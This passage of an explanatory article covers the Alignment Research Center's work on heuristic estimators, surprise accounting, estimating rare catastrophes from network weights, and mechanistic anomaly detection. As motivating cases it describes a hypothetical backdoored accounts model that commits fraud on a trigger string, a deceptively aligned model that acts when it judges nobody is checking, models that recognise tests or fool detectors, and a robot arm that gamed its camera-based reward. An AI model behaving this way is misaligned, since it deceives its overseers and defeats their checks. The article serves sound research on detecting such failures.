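To rule out such behaviour, the 2022 paper proposed six properties for an estimator. The estimate of a known constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. If an argument proves that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate should not be negative. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. The estimator should treat quantities as independent unless an argument suggests they are related. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

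An estimator can easily violate them. Suppose an estimator always takes the midpoint between the best provable upper and lower bounds. If A and B are each 0 or 1 but are too complicated to prove anything else about, it estimates 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products must equal 1 and the rest must equal 0, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

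The 2024 paper adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expects a further argument to raise its estimate from 90 to 92, it should already be estimating 92. The simplest formal version is called iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ contained in it,

$$G(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi') = G(Y \mid \Pi')$$

For example, with no arguments, the estimator's present estimate is 90, so its prediction of its estimate after it is given the digit for √101 should also be 90. A second property, error orthogonality, requires that, by the estimator's own estimate, its errors are uncorrelated with any estimate it could already have made. Otherwise, the estimator could use the correlation to reduce the error.

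These properties were hard to use. An estimator might satisfy iterated estimation by detecting questions about its own output and returning the required answer, without estimating any better. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried requiring the errors to average out over a known distribution of problems. In one of their two test problems, an exact solution of the simplest kind was computationally intractable. In the other, the resulting estimator sometimes gave a negative answer for a quantity that can only be positive. They rejected this approach and left open how to state the principle formally. A general heuristic estimator is therefore still a hypothetical program with a partial list of requirements.

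### Why there should be anything to find

A heuristic argument can correct a wrong default assumption only if there is a relation to point out. ARC is confident that there usually is one because of a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, Gowers would expect that someone could explain why, even without a proof. A trained network's low error is also a coincidence in this sense, since random weights would almost never produce it.

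The principle does not apply to every oddity. Hilton, an ARC researcher who co-wrote the 2024 paper, gives the example of the 1,024 possibilities that can be specified with 10 bits. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen for no particular reason, so only a clear excess over ten needs explaining.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Take a circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and suppose that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and if the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement, each would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing such an output. The chance that none of them does is about

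$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

For n = 10, this probability is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits do have the property for a reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns n zeros at the end into n ones.

The conjecture is that a single fast program can recognise all such reasons. The program receives a circuit and advice whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit. It must accept every circuit with the property when given suitable advice, and reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. If the figure were 100%, the claim would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

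Nobody has proved the conjecture. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies much stronger ones. This makes the conjecture a bolder claim without adding evidence for it. ARC acknowledges that it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense if the conjecture were disproved. A proof would establish that the advice exists and that a program can check it, but would still leave the large problem of finding it.

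### Surprise accounting

An explanation that is free to be as long and detailed as its author likes can account for anything. ARC therefore measures both how much of a coincidence an explanation removes and how much of a coincidence the explanation itself requires. It measures both in bits, where an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and calls the method surprise accounting:

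$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight inputs. It has two halves, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates. Both halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. NOT gates appear in various places. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

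With **no explanation**, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each carries 1 bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

**The final gate is an OR.** An OR gate outputs TRUE unless both its inputs are FALSE, so on random inputs it outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Noting that the gate is an OR and not an AND takes 1 bit. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25.

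**The NOT gates follow a pattern.** Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of the two has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. Counterparts in the first layer therefore always have opposite values, a correlation of −1. As long as the AND and OR gates appear random, this correlation halves with each layer, reaching −0.125 at the two inputs of the final gate. Both of those inputs are FALSE with probability 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), so the final gate outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125. The pattern covers 15 pairs and uses 15 bits, in addition to the 1 bit for the OR gate. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or about 91.17 bits, for a total of 107.17.

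**The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern.** Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This adds 7 bits to the total, one for each pair of gates. Together, the two patterns make the bottom half the opposite of the top half, just as "not A or not B" is the opposite of "A and B". One half is therefore always TRUE, and so is the final OR gate. No surprise remains, so the total is 23 bits.

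| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Full pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is a proof, but the method does not require one. The two explanations before it prove nothing and still remove more than half of the surprise. ARC also knows that a better explanation is unlikely, because its researcher built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying its opposite into the bottom half. In general, ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, also measured in bits, and expects no better explanation if the two match.

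#### What this measures that simulation accuracy does not

Simulation accuracy cannot distinguish the full pattern from the bare statement "this circuit always outputs TRUE", because a simulator who reads either one predicts all 256 outputs correctly. In surprise accounting, the bare statement only repeats the coincidence, so the total stays at 256 bits. A table of all the outputs also gives a total of 256 bits, 1 for each entry. An explanation counts as an improvement if it takes fewer bits than the coincidence it removes, and the full pattern takes 233 fewer. If a network has memorised a set of unrelated facts, though, a table may be the shortest explanation, and ARC would accept it.

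The method also gives rare failures more weight than an average does. Suppose the explanation of the accounts model is that each answer is honest with probability 0.99999. Over 100,000 questions with one false answer, this leaves about 18 bits of surprise, nearly all of it from the false answer. If the trigger is a string of ten lower-case letters, specifying it takes about 47 bits, which is more than it would save. Over 300,000 questions with three false answers, the surprise is 54 bits, so the explanation that includes the trigger needs fewer bits in total. Including the trigger would improve simulation accuracy by the same 0.001 percentage points in both cases. But the method counts only false answers that are among the questions, so an analyst who has seen none has no reason to include the trigger.

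ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026, includes the same kind of accounting for a network with ten weights. The network receives two numbers and outputs the position of the second largest, with an error rate of about one in 13,000. ARC's explanation divides the possible inputs into six regions and checks the network's behaviour in each. The total is 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in four of the regions, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that are each equal to within one part in 2,048. Almost no surprise remains after that. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, and it defines full understanding as such a match.

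For deeper networks, the number of regions grows exponentially, and an explanation that checked each one would need more bits than the weights contain. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding a network with 432 weights, but did not succeed.

### An estimate in place of a bound

ARC's first test of heuristic arguments on a trained transformer used the same network design as the compact proofs, in which the network outputs the largest of several numbers. In those proofs, allowing for the worst case could turn a quantity of about 1.8 into a bound of about 97, according to slides published by the Topos Institute (2024). The slides mention heuristic arguments as a possible remedy.

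Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, studied a version that receives ten different numbers, each with 64 possible values. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, far too many to check. The quantity to estimate is the average probability that the network assigns to the right answer. For each possible largest number, the estimate takes four steps:

1. Work out from the weights how the attention scores are distributed.
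2. Convert the scores into attention weights, treating the scores of different positions as independent.
3. Add up the contributions to the score of each possible answer, treating these as independent too.
4. Convert these scores into the probability of the right answer.

The overall estimate is the average over all possible largest numbers. To save computation, Wu summarised each distribution by ten numbers, the means of its ten equal parts. Some of the independence assumptions are false. In step 3, for example, Wu multiplies the attention given to a number by that number's contribution as if the two were independent, although both depend on that number. The estimate leaves in the resulting error, which a proof would have to bound.

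The calculation took about three seconds. For the trained network, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. Wu also made 100 damaged versions by adding random noise to the weights. For these, the estimate was about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. A finer summary of the distributions gave lower estimates, so some of the overestimate may come from using only ten numbers.

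Wu's estimate for the trained network was far closer to the true value than the best short proof by Gross and colleagues, which gave a bound 4.6 points below the true accuracy. The comparison is rough, because Gross and colleagues measured the share of right answers, and their networks take four numbers as input. Wu's estimates also tended to make the networks look better than they were, which a proved bound cannot do. Even the error of 0.002 points for the trained network is twice the accounts model's failure rate.

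Wu had not done the surprise accounting for this estimate and strongly suspected it would exceed the budget, which is roughly the number of parameters in the network. An estimate can therefore be accurate without being a good explanation by ARC's standard.

### Relations that nobody points out

The accuracy of a heuristic estimate is limited by how well the analyst has searched for structure. An analyst who overlooks the component that detects the trigger in the accounts model will assume by default that nothing unusual happens there, and will underestimate the rate of false answers. The analyst can't detect this error from the calculation itself, just as one couldn't tell from the first estimate for consecutive primes that one of the two numbers is always even.

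Correct arguments can also mislead. In the square-root example, the digit for √104 is 9, and presenting only that calculation raises the estimate from 90 to 94.5, further from the true sum of 78. Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some, however good the estimator is. The arguments therefore need to come from a search that does not favour a particular answer.

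ARC hopes to automate the search for explanations. It would start with a general explanation with many adjustable parameters and tune them to minimise total surprise while the network trains. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that such a search may look in the wrong places. Scheming might contribute nothing to a model's performance in training, and the search would still have to explain it without wasting effort on countless other details that also contribute nothing. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now has much clearer answers to most of these questions, but conceded that critics may not find them more comforting.

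Structure that somebody has deliberately hidden is even harder to find. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If somebody scrambled a network's weights this way, no search of the finished network would find the structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one ARC researcher's personal view, proposes watching training and recording each structure as it forms. That would not help a company that receives a finished model from somebody else. The researcher also acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate, and would regard continued failure as "a huge red flag".

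Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can. This work builds on the earlier theory, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) traces one of its main tools, cumulant propagation, to the 2022 paper.

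## Estimating behaviour from the weights instead of from samples

ARC wants to beat sampling because of a quantity that sampling can rarely measure. Suppose developers build a catastrophe detector C, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. For a model M and a distribution of inputs D, the chance of a catastrophe is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))\,]$$

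ARC proposes to use this number in training. Developers would adjust D to maximize the number, so that the inputs concentrate on situations where the model is likely to fail, while adjusting M to minimize it. ARC acknowledges that a model cleverer than the detector could fool it, and treats that as a separate problem.

When catastrophes are too rare to appear in any affordable sample, the sampling estimate is 0, and training has nothing to reduce.

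With a better estimator, developers would not need to find an input that triggers the failure. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president. The tester could instead fill in those details at random. Very few of the resulting articles would convince the model, but a good enough estimator could still show that the chance of a catastrophe is above zero.

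### Three conditions at one in a million

ARC illustrates the possible gain with a detector that returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. For the accounts model, the conditions might be that an answer names a false supplier, gives a new bank account and marks the payment as urgent. Suppose each condition holds for one answer in a million, and an analyst knows from the structure of the model that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

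$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Seeing this happen once would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million samples each, or 3 million in total. These figures are only orders of magnitude, since a million samples would show each condition about once. A precise estimate might take a hundred times as many, which is still billions of times fewer than 10¹⁸.

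The shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If a single trigger sets off all three, they always occur together and the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A deceptively aligned model could easily have such a trigger, because its judgement that nobody is checking would set off every part of the fraud at once. ARC assumes independence in its example, but establishing it for a real model would take most of the effort.

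### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an estimate deduced from a network's weights, given a suitable explanation, can be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same computing time.

In ARC's main version, each input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. For the accounts model, c could be a company's ledger and x a question about it. The principle claims that every network design M has an estimator G with the following property. For any weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, that lets G estimate the network's average output over x in a given context. A tolerance ε sets how long G may run:

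$$\text{Time}(G) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$$

It also sets how accurate G must be:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big]$$

With ε = 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its average squared error must be no larger than that of 10,000 random samples.

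The contexts are there to prevent cheating. If G had to estimate only one number, the explanation could state that number and G could copy it. With enough possible ledgers, an explanation of limited length cannot list every answer, so it has to describe something more general about the network.

The error condition is an average over contexts, so G can be badly wrong about one ledger in a million and still meet it. Even for a single ledger, G estimates an average over questions, so the principle gives no guarantee for the worst input. The principle does cover the worst weights, because a suitable explanation has to exist even for weights that an adversary chose. But the main version does not imply that anyone could find that explanation.

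An estimator that only matched sampling would also be useless for very rare catastrophes. An event with a small probability p has a variance of about p, so the condition allows a typical error of ε√p. If p is 10⁻¹⁸ and G has time for a million runs, the permitted error is 10⁻¹², a million times larger than p. An estimator that always answered 0 would pass here. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. The safety application depends on this hope, which is not part of the principle.

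### What counts as mechanistic

The principle also requires G to be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this term, but it roughly means that G derives its estimate deductively from the network's structure, without relying on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

Suppose a network's input is a string of n bits, and a crude heuristic argument puts its average output at 0. Somebody then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average is 1. The mechanistic estimate is

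$$\frac{100}{2^n}$$

because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the default of 0 for all the others. For 20-bit inputs, this is about 0.0001. If the network in fact always outputs 1, the mechanistic estimate is terrible, and it stays terrible until somebody supplies an explanation of why the network does this.

The attraction of such a stubborn rule is that a model cannot exploit it by recognising tests and behaving well in them.

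Winer, a researcher at ARC, applies the same rule inside the network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general. It can still choose at random which inputs to examine. Suppose each number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Both kinds of estimator could check the same m numbers and add up their scores. The sampling estimator would then divide the sum by m, while the mechanistic estimator would divide it by 2³⁰, because its default assumption is that the unchecked numbers cancel out.

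ARC's argument that a method with this handicap could keep up with sampling relies on Gowers's principle that if a crude estimate is wrong by more than chance would allow, there is an explanation for the error. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs instead of the expected 50%. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. One possible reason for the difference is that several gates share inputs, and an explanation can describe the resulting correlations. Another is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify those bits, and G can run all 1,024 combinations itself. If G has time for only 512, it will do only slightly better than sampling, so ARC does not claim that mechanistic estimates will always be much more accurate than sampling.

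This argument makes the principle plausible but does not prove it, and the principle has startling consequences. ARC notes in its 2026 paper on random networks that a general version would make it possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play each other.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most successful mechanistic method so far is cumulant propagation, which works on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). These are simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies an activation function to every result. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

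Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all 0 for a Gaussian, or bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. Setting a covariance to 0 is a use of the presumption of independence, so an analyst who tracks more cumulants has to presume less.

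The method passes the cumulants through the network one layer at a time, up to some maximum order K:

1. **Inputs.** Each input is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian, so all the variances are 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. **Weights.** If the values entering a layer have means μ and covariances Σ, multiplying by the weights W gives means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ. Higher orders follow the same pattern. This step adds no error of its own.
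3. **Activation function.** ReLU turns a Gaussian into something that isn't Gaussian. The algorithm replaces the function with a series of polynomials, called a Hermite expansion, and keeps only some of the terms when it computes the new cumulants. This is where errors enter.
4. **Output.** After repeating the two previous steps for every layer, the algorithm returns the means of the final layer.

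A small example shows what each order contributes. A network has one input X, drawn from a standard Gaussian, and two neurons, a = max(X, 0) and b = max(−X, 0). Its output is max(a + b − 1, 0), whose true average is 0.167.

| Cumulants of a and b in the estimate | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Means | 0 |
| Means and variances | 0.238 |
| Means, variances and covariance | 0.153 |
| All of these and the third order | 0.165 |

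The mean of a + b − 1 is −0.20, so an analyst who tracks only means expects ReLU to return 0. Including the variances allows for the times when a + b is larger than usual, but overstates how much a + b varies. Because a and b are never positive together, their covariance is negative, and including it reduces the estimated spread. The third order accounts for the skew of a + b towards large values.

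Including more orders takes more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has about 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting each ordering of the same neurons separately. ARC found a compressed form for the third and higher orders that speeds up the calculation by a factor of about the width n without changing the answer.

Low orders are enough for a wide network with random weights because each neuron adds up many small contributions and is therefore close to Gaussian. Two different neurons usually have a covariance of only about 1/√n, so the terms the algorithm drops shrink quickly as the network gets wider. A neuron's variance does not shrink like this, and the algorithm needs separate corrections for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When ARC's researchers removed these corrections, the error no longer fell with width.

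### Results for random networks

In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proved that cumulant propagation can be faster than sampling. To reach a mean squared error of order ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because it needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. The faster version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less.

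The theorem assumes that the weights are independent random draws from a Gaussian, that the number of layers stays fixed while the width grows, and that the activation functions are polynomials. ReLU isn't a polynomial, but ARC's researchers expect the proof to extend to it. The gain of a factor of n applies only when the target accuracy is at least about what sampling would reach with n² runs. The error is an average over random choices of weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be much worse.

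The experiments used ReLU. For networks with 4 hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions of the method were more accurate than sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes with a squared error more than 100 times lower. The researchers obtained the reference values by running each network on about 17 billion samples. They measured compute in arithmetic operations, which favours their method somewhat, because minor operations take up most of its running time in the current code.

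The faster versions' advantage over sampling shrank as networks got deeper. They beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with 4. With 8, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. ARC's researchers conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, a deeper network has to be proportionally wider to keep the same accuracy.

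#### Rare events

The researchers also tested rare events by replacing the last activation function with a threshold, so that the output was 1 if a neuron's value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. They estimated the probability of a 1 using third-order cumulants and about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network.

Sampling with N runs does worse than always guessing 0 once the probability falls below 1/N. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error below 30% when the probability was 100 times lower than 1/N, about 2 in a million. It beat every other method in the comparison until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N, about 2 in 100 million.

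The accounts model's failure rate of one in 100,000 is well within this range, but the failure has a different kind of cause. A neuron in a random network exceeds 3 when many small contributions happen to add up, and a few cumulants describe this well. A model that gives a false answer after a particular string of ten letters does so because of a precise mechanism that training or an adversary put there. Means, covariances and skewness could be almost the same with or without that mechanism.

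### A public test at greater depth

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to outsiders in May 2026 through a contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts research competitions. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the average activation of each neuron in the last layer within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

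The main rounds have not supported this so far. Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. A participant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that third-order cumulant propagation beat sampling by a factor of 46 at 4 layers but only 1.3 at 32, where it was also unstable. The survey relied partly on a language model to digest the entries, and it can't show what the best methods were because the top teams on the leaderboard had published nothing.

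For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, so a win for such a method would be weaker evidence than a win in Phase 1 would have been. Entries close on 17 October 2026. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an entrant's report from August, describes a mixture of three parts covariance propagation and one part sampling that did better than either alone. The mixture is useful but isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense.

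Phase 1 shows that ARC's existing method loses its advantage on networks that are deep relative to their width, even when the weights are random and so contain no learned structure. This does not refute the matching sampling principle, which allows for undiscovered methods.

### From random networks to trained ones

Results on trained language models have been weaker. Hilton describes experiments with Gabe Wu on transformers with one to four layers, where the rare event was the model predicting a particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely next one. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method that used the model's internals split each final-layer activation into two pieces and recombined every first piece with every second piece, as if the two were independent.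 This turned n samples into n² artificial ones. It was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for the bias. The method used only the last layer, so the experiments are only weak evidence of what a fuller analysis could achieve.

Cumulant propagation does not carry over directly to trained networks, because training can create structure that the method leaves out. In 2025, ARC studied a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. For worst-case weights in that layer, the largest cumulants may be of high order, so dropping the high orders can make the estimate very inaccurate.

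ARC instead treats the value just before the final activation function as a polynomial in the inputs, with coefficients supplied by the explanation. The cumulants of that value are then infinite sums of products of these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sums by brute force. For layers that are merely large, ARC had made partial progress on a faster method. Even a complete solution would not cover deeper networks or networks in which every layer is trained. ARC has also matched sampling on several purely mathematical problems, such as estimating the volume of the intersection of random half-spaces, but these too involve random objects.

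#### Finding explanations during training

The main version of the principle doesn't specify how to find an explanation, so ARC has a second version, called "train and explain". For any training algorithm T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that follows the same training run and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. As training builds structure into the weights, E records it. If E takes as long as T, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

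This version guarantees accuracy only on average, over both training runs and contexts. A developer who trains a single large model wants to know about that model, and the estimates could be inaccurate for it even if they are accurate on average.

The estimator also has to take the explanation as given. Suppose T tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can record this as it happens, but there may be no short proof of it from the finished weights. ARC accepts explanations that cannot be checked because the accuracy guarantee covers the whole procedure of training and explaining.

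It is still unclear what E should record. Winer's best guess is that structure is a kind of compression. The game-playing network AlphaZero learned without human training data, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all its weights. But running that program means repeating the training. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. He describes this part of the work as half-baked.

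The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to start with random networks, for which it has methods that work, and adapt those methods at each step of training. ARC says that estimation is challenging even for tiny trained networks, and that its work on random networks is still incomplete.

#### Real data

The theorems and the contest assume that inputs come from a known mathematical distribution, but nobody has a formula for the questions people will ask a chatbot. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raised the related objection that explanations of real models must rest on empirical regularities. It is then hard to decide which regularities to allow. If "the model has always answered honestly" might count as one, the estimate would again depend on extrapolating from tests.

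Winer (2026) answers by treating the data and the model differently. He agrees that nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so an analyst has to measure it. He considers this safe because nothing has optimised the world to fool the analyst. But training has optimised the model's weights to look good, so the analysis of the model must still be mechanistic.

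In his simplest example, the inputs come from a Gaussian with a known variance but an unknown mean. The analyst uses samples to estimate the mean and then calculates the model's average behaviour from the resulting distribution. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model fails whenever the input exceeds 4, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. A thousand inputs would probably include no failures, but they determine the mean to within about 0.03, which lets the analyst calculate the failure rate with a typical error of about 13%.

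The calculation depends on the inputs being Gaussian. If large values are more common than in a Gaussian distribution, the estimate could be far too low, and a thousand ordinary inputs might not reveal the error. Winer's distinction also becomes less clear when people choose inputs to cause a failure, as a fraudster would with the accounts model, because those inputs have been selected against the model's user. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on real data, though he now sees it as a set of well-defined technical questions.

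### ARC's two bets

Christiano thinks ARC's plan rests on two bets. One is that Gowers's principle holds for every computational phenomenon, including the behaviour of neural networks. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results well enough for their calculations to agree roughly with experiment. On this view, a large language model differs from the systems they study only in being far more complicated.

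ARC's other bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. Mathematicians both discover and explain phenomena by hand, and ARC hopes that its automated search for explanations can likewise keep up with training. Christiano puts the chance of this below 50%. The history of mathematics is limited evidence for it, because mathematicians can choose problems they have some hope of solving, while an overseer has to explain whatever training has produced.

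Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. These are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the overall risk of an AI takeover by about 2% in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. He considers the bet specific enough to test, and thinks there is a significant chance that, if it fails, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

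## Mechanistic anomaly detection: asking whether the usual explanation still applies

A company that cannot estimate in advance how often the accounts model will cheat could still check each answer as it arrives. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposal for doing this by comparing the mechanism behind a new output with the mechanism behind the model's behaviour on trusted inputs. If the two differ, the detector flags the output.

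### The diamond in the vault

ARC developed the proposal while working on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), a problem it had described in an earlier report of the same name. Latent knowledge is information a model has worked out internally but does not include in its output. The problem is to extract this information even when people cannot check it.

In ARC's standard example, a diamond lies in a vault under several cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour if the owner takes a given action, such as locking a door. A program searches many possible actions for one after which the predicted footage still shows the diamond. But the footage would look the same if a thief swapped the diamond for a fake or fed the cameras a false picture, so the program might pick an action that leads to either outcome. The model may well represent the difference internally, since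 predicting what a tampered camera shows usually requires representing the tampering somehow.

Something similar happened in a real experiment, which Neyman (2023) recalls in *Heuristic Arguments*. OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball.

An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra part of the model that answers "is the diamond safe?", on cases where people know the answer. The reporter might learn to translate what the model has computed, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the footage would believe. These two reporters give the same answers whenever people judge the case correctly, so the training examples don't determine which one training produces. They disagree when the footage fools people, which is when the owner most needs a correct answer.

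MAD does not rely on the model's answer to such a question. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes MAD as an alternative approach to ELK that looks for signs that an output is untrustworthy instead of trying to obtain a trustworthy one.

### From a trusted set to a flag

Christiano wrote up the proposal for the Alignment Research Center in 2022. For the vault, it amounts to four steps:

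1. Collect a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is.
2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in these situations.
3. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in a new situation, work out how much of that prediction the explanation accounts for.
4. Flag the prediction if the explanation leaves too much of it unaccounted for.

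In step 2, ARC wants an explanation of how these particular weights, run on these inputs, produce the prediction of a stable diamond. Saying that the model learned from real footage, in which diamonds stay where they are, only explains where the model came from. The explanation has to account for millions of pixels forming a diamond, the cameras agreeing on it from different angles, and the diamond staying the same from one frame to the next.

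Suppose the model simulates physics in detail. The explanation might be that the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The usual explanation fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, but the thief caused an enormous disturbance and engineered it to leave the arrangement unchanged. ARC suspects that nobody could steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason.

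#### How much the explanation captures

In the general version, f(x) is a number that describes some property of the model's output on input x, and D is the trusted set. On a new input x*, the detector splits the difference between f(x*) and the trusted average into two parts:

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)] = \text{part due to the usual reasons} + \text{remainder}$$

A large remainder is grounds for a flag.

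Let f be the amount the accounts model approves for payment. On the trusted set, f averages 1,000 euros and varies because the model matches each invoice with an order and approves the total. Suppose a paper supplier and a cleaning firm then each send an invoice for 9,000 euros, and the model approves both in full, so each payment is 8,000 euros above the average. The matching process accounts for 7,900 of those 8,000 euros for the paper supplier but only 200 for the cleaning firm, where the other 7,800 come from some other process in the network. The detector therefore flags the payment to the cleaning firm, although nothing in the invoice or the approval looks odd.

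Calculating this split is the hard part. In 2022 ARC had no general method and was working on the special case in which covariance propagation, the second-order version of cumulant propagation, accurately predicts how much f varies on the trusted set. ARC also thought causal scrubbing might provide a usable definition of an explanation, though it expected similar difficulties.

#### The same test with a heuristic estimator

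Christiano and colleagues later restated the test using a heuristic estimator G, the hypothetical program that estimates a quantity from the arguments it receives. Let M be the model and L(x, M(x)) its loss on input x, where a low loss means good performance. With no arguments, G should treat M like a network with random weights and estimate a high loss. The analyst looks for a set of arguments Π that brings the estimate for the trusted inputs down to the low value that M really achieves:

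$$G\big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x, M(x))] \mid \Pi\big) \ \text{is low}$$

Now suppose M also has a low loss on a new input x*. The detector asks G to estimate that loss from the same arguments, and flags x* if the estimate is wrong:

$$L(x^*, M(x^*)) \ \text{is low, but} \ G\big(L(x^*, M(x^*)) \mid \Pi\big) \ \text{is high}$$

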